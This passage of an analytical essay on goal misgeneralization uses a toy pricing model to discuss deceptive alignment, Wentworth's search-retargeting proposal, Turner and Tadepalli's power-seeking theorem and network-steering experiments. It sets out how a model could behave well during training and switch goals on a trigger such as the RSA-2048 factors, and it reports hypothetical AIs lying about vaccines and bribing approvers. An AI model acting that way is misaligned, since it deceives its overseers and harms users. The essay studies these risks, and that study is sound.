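A formula can also fail without pursuing any goal. A model that trained only in markets where *b* is 1 might learn (*a* − *c*)/2. If *b* is 2, *a* is 100 and *c* is 20, the model makes 40 units, which sell at cost and earn no profit, while 20 units would have earned 800. Nobody would naturally describe this as success at some other task. Every mistake is a success in some imaginary market, so it means little that this one would maximize profit in a market where *b* is 1.

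Langosco and colleagues distinguish agents from devices using a test by Orseau and colleagues of which description fits a system better. In a small grid, the test gave a 99.99 per cent probability that a policy was an agent when it always went to the place where its target had been in training. The probability was about 7 per cent for a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues admit that choosing a useful range of goals for the test is generally hard.

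Shah and colleagues also require that the model be capable of what its designers intended, meaning that a little tuning would make it do so. Their example is an assistant that books flights by scoring them on cost, stops and night travel. Several sets of weights fit the user's past bookings equally well, and the assistant learns one that favours expensive night flights, so it books the flight the user would like least. Changing the three weights would correct this. But no choice of weights could make the assistant minimise daytime flights, because it doesn't measure them.

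The assistant does a small search when it compares flights, but the same test also applies to formulas. A model that computes (*a* − *wc*)/(2*b*) with *w* at zero has misgeneralized its goal, because it could easily learn to take account of cost. A model that computes *a*/(2*b*) and has no input for cost merely lacks a capability, because it couldn't easily learn to do so. The test classifies the two models differently even though they give the same answer in every market. The firm loses 500 with either one, but the difference matters to someone who wants to repair the model.

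An agent that competently pursues a wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did little harm, but when it followed the misleading bot, it scored far below random behaviour. The seller's case is milder. At a unit cost of 60, the revenue formula does worse than doing nothing but better than choosing at random between 0 and 100 units, which loses 1,333 on average.

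The harm depends largely on what the system can do. In one of Shah and colleagues' hypothetical stories, an assistant that has learned to book restaurants tells its user something false about vaccines so that she will go to a restaurant during a pandemic. In another, a programming system whose goal is to get humans to approve its code steals money to bribe them. A formula that outputs a quantity can't do either. It can order too much, but the quantity it can order and the price limit the damage. The supplier who charges 600 can make that damage large, but in that case it is the supplier who is optimizing.

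Derive-and-solve can select more kinds of action if its objective includes variables for them. If the profit function has a variable for money spent on misleading advertisements, and these advertisements raise profit, the solver will calculate the most profitable amount to spend on them. But the method is limited to actions covered by its equations, while a system that generates its own plans might produce one that nobody had put into an equation.

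### Deceptive alignment

The most serious version of a wrongly learned goal is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to protect a different goal. Hubinger explained it on AXRP with the maze whose exit has a green arrow. Suppose the model wants to reach the arrow but knows that training selects models that reach the exit. If it goes to the arrow when the arrow is not at the exit, training will change its goal. It therefore goes to the exit during training, keeps its goal, and heads for arrows once nobody can correct it.

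Ordinary tests may not expose such a model, because it checks for signs that it is being tested. Hubinger borrows an example from Paul Christiano involving RSA-2048, a very large number with two prime factors that nobody has found. A model could behave well until it came across the two factors, which it could check by multiplying them. Its trainers couldn't stage this situation, because they would have to find the factors themselves.

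Hubinger describes this as a problem with mesa-optimizers, but a first-order condition can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a solver maximizes revenue, but its trainers want it to maximize profit. With a unit cost of 20, the trainers want it to make 40 units, which bring in revenue of 2,400, but making 50 would bring in 2,500. The solver gives one answer, *q*, in training and then chooses the quantity in *N* later markets. It will make 40 units in each of those markets if the trainers correct it, and 50 if they leave it alone.

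Let the probability that they leave it alone be 1 − (*q* − 40)²/100, which falls from 1 at 40 units to zero at 50. The solver's expected revenue, counting the training market, is then

2,500 − (*q* − 50)² + *N*(2,500 − (*q* − 40)²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*q* = (50 + 40*N*) / (1 + *N*).

The solver makes 50 units with no later markets, 45 with one, about 40.9 with ten, and about 40.1 with a hundred. The larger the post-training gain it calculates, the better its output conceals its goal, even though it never compares two plans.

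Whether a solver can do this depends on the second term of the objective, which describes how the solver's present answer affects what it will do later. The profit function of a single market has no such term, and neither does the squared error on the examples in a prompt, which was the objective in the regression experiments. The table applies this test to each of the five procedures.

| Procedure | Could it plan around its own training? |
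|---|---|
| Stored answer | No. It could hold one answer for training and another for later use, but whatever filled the table would have done the planning. |
| Fixed formula | No. It could evaluate the expression above for any *N*, but someone or something else would have derived it. |
| Derive-and-solve | Yes, if its objective includes later markets and the effect of its present answer on them. |
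| Iterative solver | Yes, on the same condition, by improving a trial answer. |
| Enumerate-and-score | Yes, on the same condition, by scoring several answers. |

A stored answer or a fixed formula could behave like a deceptive model. It could make 40 units until the factors of RSA-2048 appear in its input and 50 from then on. Training wouldn't remove this rule, because the factors would never appear during training. But training wouldn't favour the rule either, so someone would probably have to add it on purpose. Training can favour a planner with the wrong goal, however, because planning earns it good scores.

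The condition is demanding even for derive-and-solve, because the solver needs a goal that extends beyond its current answer and information about how its trainers respond to what it does. A solver for firms' problems would be very unlikely to acquire either by itself. A general language model might have been trained on a good deal of text about how developers train such models, and it could use a solver as one of its tools. The deception would then come from the model's own goals, if it had any, though a model that merely predicted what a deceptive system would do might carry out the same calculation.

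Shah and colleagues point out that a deceptive model has to know that its behaviour isn't what people want, so researchers could look for that knowledge inside it. The revenue formula contains no such knowledge, but its error is much easier to detect. The formula gives the same answer whether or not anyone is testing it, so testing it on a single market with a unit cost of 20 would reveal the error. In the same test, a deceptive solver that expected a hundred later markets would answer 40.1.

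## Whether an analytic solver can be redirected

Developers may want to change a model's goal after training, perhaps because the model learned the wrong one. But a user can also write a prompt with a different aim, a company can train the model further for its own purposes, and an attacker can steal the parameters and edit them. The same feature may let overseers correct a model and let others hijack it. If changing one input makes a solver equally good at serving another goal, anyone who controls that input can make the solver safer or more dangerous.

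How easily a solver can be redirected also depends on where its goal is. Anyone who writes the prompt can change a goal given there, but changing a goal that training has fixed in the parameters takes further training or direct access to the parameters.

### What would have to change in each procedure

Suppose a city buys the single seller's firm and wants it to consider its customers as well as its profit. The buyers' gain, or surplus, is *bq*²/2. If the city gives this gain a weight of *L*, the firm's objective becomes

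(*a* − *bq* − *c*)*q* + *Lbq*²/2.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*q* = (*a* − *c*)/((2 − *L*)*b*).

When *L* is zero, this is the old formula. When *L* is 1, a dollar gained by buyers counts as much as a dollar of profit, and the firm increases output until the price equals the unit cost. The table uses the earlier numbers, with *a* at 100, *b* at 1 and *c* at 20.

| Weight *L* | Quantity | Price | Profit | Buyers' gain |
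|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 53.33 | 46.67 | 1,422 | 1,422 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 3,200 |

A network that computes (*a* − *c*)/(2*b*) therefore needs only one edit, from 2 to 1, to serve the city's new goal in every market of this kind. Further training with a new reward could make the same change. Even a table of stored answers is easy to redirect here by doubling every answer, because the new best quantity is always twice the old one. But doubling works only because the two goals are so closely related. If the factory can make at most 30 units, the best quantity is 30 under both goals, and doubling gives 60.

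Some other goals have no coefficient to edit. Suppose the city cares about employment. If every unit takes an hour of labour and the city values each hour at 10, lowering *c* by 10 gives the right quantity, 45. But if the firm can choose between workers and machines, the formula can't make that choice, because it outputs only a quantity.

Or suppose inspectors visit any factory that makes more than 35 units, and the manager would give up 200 in profit to avoid a visit. The best choice is then 35 units, which earn 1,575, because 40 units are worth only 1,400 to the manager after subtracting the 200. Someone could get 35 from the old formula by entering a false unit cost of 30, but they would have to know already that 35 was the answer.

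Derive-and-solve accepts any objective whose first-order condition it can solve. It can handle the city's goal with the same method, and with more variables it could also handle the choice between workers and machines. But it gets the manager's problem wrong, because a fixed penalty doesn't affect the slope and the derivative is still zero at 40. The solver would also have to check the point where inspections begin. Enumerate-and-score only has to evaluate the objective, so it finds 35 as long as 35 is on its list.

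| Procedure | What has to change | What it can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | The stored numbers, or a step applied to all of them | Serve any goal, but someone else has to work out the answers |
| Fixed formula | A coefficient | Serve goals in the same family |
| Derive-and-solve | The objective it receives | Serve any objective whose first-order condition it can solve |
| Iterative solver | The objective or its slope | Serve any objective whose slopes lead to a good answer |
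| Enumerate-and-score | The scoring rule | Serve any objective it can evaluate, if a good option is on its list |

A prompt can change the objective in the last three procedures if the objective is an input. It can't change the coefficient in a fixed formula, but it can supply false values for *a*, *b* and *c*. For example, falsely reporting a subsidy of 80 per unit changes the cost to −60, and the formula then gives 80 units. An attacker who manipulates the formula this way has to know which quantity they want, whereas with derive-and-solve they only have to know what they want to achieve.

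### The proposal to retarget a search

John Wentworth proposed using this kind of flexibility to make AI systems safe. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he argues that researchers with good enough tools for examining networks could skip more complicated safety schemes and "just retarget the search".

The proposal assumes a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which an AI would develop its own internal concept of something people want it to aim at, such as human values or what the user intends. It also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the AI. Researchers would find both, then rewire the search process to aim at the concept.

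Wentworth thinks researchers may have to build the target from several of the AI's concepts, since a single one might not match what they want. They may also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is only partly formed, so that the AI never has a chance to pursue a bad goal competently. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in the AI's concepts than "human values".

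If the method works, it removes the problem of a model learning a goal that differs from the intended one, because researchers set the goal directly. They still have to choose a good goal, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He suggests that if either assumption fails, other safety schemes might fail too. Alternatively, the system might not be very dangerous, if dangerous intelligence requires a retargetable search.

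*The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) adds that the AI's concept of the target may be too vague. It argues that a retargeted model might do the right things for a while, but that the concept could develop in several directions as the model learned more. The city's goal has this weakness because *bq*²/2 equals the buyers' gain only if the price falls by the same amount with each extra unit. If the solver later learned that prices in its market follow a curve, the original instruction wouldn't determine whether it kept adding *bq*²/2 or calculated the buyers' true gain.

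### Shah's objections and the chess engine

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah called the proposal an interesting baseline but doubted the claim that the systems people worry about would contain a retargetable search. He considered it a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported by fairly weak arguments. He also thought other schemes would cope better with poor interpretability tools. For example, in a debate between two AIs, one AI could use limited information about the other's internal activity to warn a judge, whereas retargeting needs nearly complete information.

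His other objection is about efficiency. A model that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is coming up with those plans. If the part that proposes plans still produces ones suited to the old goal, changing how the model ranks them may achieve little.

Wentworth replied that he expected many of a search's shortcuts to depend on the environment rather than on the goal. A route-finding program, for example, can still use straight-line distance after someone changes the destination.

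Shah then distinguished two designs. In one, the whole AI is a search for ways to achieve a single goal. He saw no reason why training wouldn't fill such a system with shortcuts that serve only that goal. In the other, the AI formulates problems and passes them to a search subroutine. Shah didn't count this design as a mesa-optimizer because he couldn't see what its mesa-objective would be. He also asked which part the researchers would retarget. Wentworth, who had this design in mind, answered that they should change only the "outermost call", the problem that all the others serve. The system could still give itself whatever smaller problems it needed to solve.

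They also disagreed about how retargetable people are. Wentworth pointed to a colleague who had been given very different jobs, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and getting books shipped abroad by Christmas. He took this as evidence of a retargetable search in the human brain, though he thought most people rely on habit most of the time. Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget a human, even with full access to the brain. By the end, he accepted that Wentworth's design was plausible, but he still expected real systems to be more specialized.

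Another commenter, apparently Mark Xu, used the chess engine Stockfish to argue that retargeting would take a lot of work. Stockfish searches through moves, but much of its speed comes from heuristics for judging which positions are likely to win, and it can look up the results of endgames in a table. If someone wanted it to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has, the search could stay the same, but the heuristics for winning would be useless and the whole endgame table would have to be recomputed. A retargeted AI might therefore lose to rivals that had kept their specialized shortcuts.

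One reply was that an AI with general intelligence must already be good at many tasks. The reply held that if researchers retargeted all the relevant systems, the AI could serve human values well enough, though inefficiently. Xu thought efficiency would matter even under moderate competition. The objection is more serious if more of an AI's ability is specific to its goal, and the Stockfish example shows only that this share can be large.

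### If the model solves instead of searching

Under Wentworth's broad definition of search, the proposal also covers a derive-and-solve system that is general enough. Researchers would replace the function that the system differentiates, and the same rules of calculus would apply to the new one.

Some of the objections are weaker for an analytic solver, because it has no separate component that proposes plans and might still serve the old goal. But someone has to choose the variables in its equations, and that choice similarly limits the plans it can produce. If the only variable is the quantity, giving the solver the city's goal won't lead it to suggest a safer product or a discount for poorer customers.

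The solver could also contain shortcuts of the kind Xu describes. The profit curve always bends downwards in the seller's market, so training might have produced a solver that never checks whether its solution is a maximum. Suppose the city now gives the buyers' gain a weight of 3. The objective becomes 80*q* + *q*²/2, which bends upwards, and the first-order condition gives the minimum, at −80 units. If the firm can make between 0 and 100 units, the best choice is to make 100 and give them away. A solver that checked for a maximum and compared the ends of the range would find this solution.

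An analytic solver limits the proposal most when the target is a learned concept. A network might represent "what the user intends" as a component that scores any situation it receives. Enumerate-and-score could pass each option to this component, and an iterative solver could follow its gradient. Derive-and-solve would need the component's whole calculation in a form that its algebra can handle, and with thousands of parameters, it could rarely solve the resulting equation. It would work only for targets that someone had managed to write as a fairly simple function, which are the targets people are most likely to get slightly wrong.

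If the model contains only a fixed formula, researchers can't retarget it in Wentworth's sense. They can only correct it within its family, as with the city's weight on buyers, or replace it. This loss is partly offset because nobody else can turn the formula to an unrelated goal either.

A predictor raises a different difficulty because the objective in its solver is only one that it models. If researchers replaced profit with total welfare in the solver, the predictor would write that the single seller made 80 units instead of the actual 40, but it wouldn't acquire the goal of helping buyers. Wentworth's advice to change the outermost call doesn't help if no call in the system has a goal beyond predicting the next word.

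### A theorem that doesn't require search

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, define retargetability mathematically, without referring to a system's internal workings. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter *θ*, such as a list of rewards, and produces an outcome, possibly with some randomness. For two sets of outcomes *A* and *B*, a setting of *θ* favours *B* if it makes an outcome in *B* more likely than one in *A*.

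In the simplest version, the procedure is retargetable from *A* to *B* if a single rearrangement of the parameter, such as swapping two rewards, turns every setting that favours *A* into one that favours *B*. The stronger version requires *n* such rearrangements. Each must produce a permitted setting, and two different rearrangements must never produce the same setting, even from different starting points.

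The theorem is that, among all the permitted rearrangements of any setting, at least *n* times as many favour *B* as favour *A*. The proof is by counting. Each setting that favours *A* leads to *n* settings that favour *B*, and no two of the resulting settings coincide.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. In a simplified version, the game ends when a ghost kills the player or the player eats a cherry or an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A player who maximizes reward chooses death in the two arrangements that give it 10. Swapping death's reward with the cherry's or the apple's in each of these produces the other four, in which the player chooses to survive. Twice as many arrangements favour survival because it includes more outcomes, and for the same reason Turner and Tadepalli describe it as seeking power,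 meaning keeping options open.

The player doesn't have to maximize anything for this to hold. The same two-to-one ratio applies to a player who always picks the outcome with the lowest reward. Another procedure in the paper takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. It amounts to a table of six stored answers, but it is retargetable because swapping 1 with any other number changes the result. A procedure that chooses death regardless of its parameter isn't retargetable.

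An analytic solver can meet the definition too. Suppose a firm has three owners, who want it to make 0, 40 and 80 units. A solver chooses the output that minimizes the sum of squared distances from the owners' wishes, each weighted by that owner's votes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the average of the three wishes, weighted by votes. The six ways of assigning 10, 5 and 0 votes to the owners give the following results.

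| Votes for 0, 40 and 80 units | Quantity |
|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 13.3 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 26.7 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 26.7 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 53.3 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 53.3 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 66.7 |

Let *A* be the quantities below 20 and *B* the rest. One of the six arrangements favours *A*, and the other five favour *B*. Swapping the first and third owners' votes turns the arrangement that favours *A* into one that favours *B*, so the solver is retargetable from *A* to *B*, although it never compares two quantities. If the dividing line were 40 instead of 20, three arrangements would favour each side, so the tendency towards *B* depends heavily on how we group the outcomes.

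The theorem counts possible settings without measuring how likely any of them are. Developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them, so "most settings" doesn't mean "most AI systems". Turner and Tadepalli also distinguish retargetability, which is a property of the training process, from seeking power, which is a property of the model it produces. Training with a reward for profit might produce (*a* − *c*)/(2*b*), and training with a reward for total welfare might produce (*a* − *c*)/*b*. The training process would then be retargetable, but a user couldn't redirect either formula with a prompt. Neither formula seeks power, since making 80 units doesn't give the firm more options later than making 40.

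Whether a training algorithm can be redirected also depends on its ability. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN explores too little to leave the first room, so no reward for items elsewhere can make it train an agent that leaves. An algorithm that explores more can find a sword in another room. If the reward for the key in the first room is higher than the reward for the sword, its agent may stay, and swapping the two rewards makes the agent leave. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training algorithms will tend to be more retargetable, and speculate that these will eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove this, and that it gives no cause for concern about an AI whose decisions aren't retargetable or whose goals match human interests.

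### Experiments that edited a network's goal

Researchers have tried to redirect a trained network by changing what happens inside it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the agents that had learned to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

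The network has 128 grids of internal values, called channels, about halfway through. Eleven of them tracked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these eleven, Mini and colleagues replaced the values in them with values from another maze. At the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, the agent's most likely move changed in 40 per cent of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent if it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly conveyed where the cheese was, but also carried other information.

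Mini and colleagues then set just one of the network's 32,768 values at this stage to 5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured how well this worked by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step along the direct path to a chosen square. Averaged over all squares in small mazes, this mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These per-step figures make the control look better than it was. An agent that takes each step correctly with a probability of 0.647 completes a ten-step path without a mistake about 1.3 per cent of the time, and with 0.695 about 2.6 per cent.

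Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. Some squares, especially those far from the route to the top right corner, were hard to get the agent to with any edit. Editing also kept the agent's goal of going to cheese and changed where the network represented the cheese, so it could equally be described as giving the agent a false belief.

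In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They found that the agent's network represents where the agent will move and where it will push each box. The network appears to build these plans by working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to revise them when a route turns out to be blocked. This process is much closer to search than anything in the regression networks.

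Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route, and added values to the network's internal state to make it plan the long one. In 200 levels they tried to make the agent itself take the longer route, and in another 200 they tried to make it push a box the longer way. The edits worked in 90.1 to 98.8 per cent of the first set and 56.2 to 80.6 per cent of the second, depending on the layer edited. Random edits of a similar size worked in about 28 to 34 per cent of the first set and 4 to 32 per cent of the second. This is strong evidence that the plans control what the agent does. But the agent still solved the puzzle, so the edits changed its route and not its goal.

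To retarget the solver, researchers would have to find the part of the network that determines what the plans are for. *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* (2024) describes a project to locate that part in a small agent and notes that researchers would also have to know how the network represents the goal they want.

A later project used an environment with a wider choice of goals. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) reports experiments in Craftax, a simplified two-dimensional game like Minecraft, with a network of about five million parameters. The researcher first looked for internal signs of the agent's next aim, such as the next item it would gather. Probes could predict these aims from the network's internal values, but probes given only the game screen's contents did about as well. Steering the agent with the values the probes had found didn't make it pursue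 other goals.

Editing the parameters worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further with new rewards, such as only for killing cows or only for making torches, and then transferred the parameters that had changed most back into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 parameters, at most 1 per cent of the network, was enough to make the original agent do as well on the new task as the retrained copy. Transferring the changes for two tasks together usually made the agent pursue both.

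The researcher interpreted these parameters as goal-specific reflexes that the transfer strengthened, and found no sign of long-range reasoning that could serve an arbitrary goal. In this respect, the agent resembles the seller's formula more than derive-and-solve. Someone can shift the weight it gives to goals that training already covered, as the city shifted the weight on buyers, but the agent has no place to insert a new goal. The researcher calls the results inconclusive and suggests that agents based on language models might have learned about so many goals that this limit would matter less.

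### Whether anyone has redirected a solver network

There seems to be no comparable experiment on a network that solves equations. The regression studies identified what their networks calculated, but they didn't replace the squared error inside a trained network with another objective and check whether the network found the new optimum.

The mesa-layer would be easy to redirect slightly because the strength of its ridge penalty, *λ*, is a parameter. For the prompt that pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, raising *λ* from 0 to 10 lowers the fitted weight from 3 to 1, much as changing *L* moves the seller's quantity. No edit of this kind would make the layer minimize absolute errors, because the sums it stores don't contain enough information for that.

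Ordinary regression networks are also poor subjects for this kind of experiment. The cheese was in a different place in each maze, so the maze network needed an internal value that varied with the cheese's position, and researchers could find and edit that value. A network that minimizes squared error in every training example doesn't need a value that specifies which objective to minimize.

Researchers could create that need by training a network on the seller's problem with a different weight *L* in each prompt. If they found the network's internal value for *L* and changed it from 0 to 1, the answer should move from 40 to 80. But a network that had learned the formula (*a* − *c*)/((2 − *L*)*b*) would also pass this test. To rule out that possibility, they would also have to insert a kind of term absent from training, such as the cubic cost.
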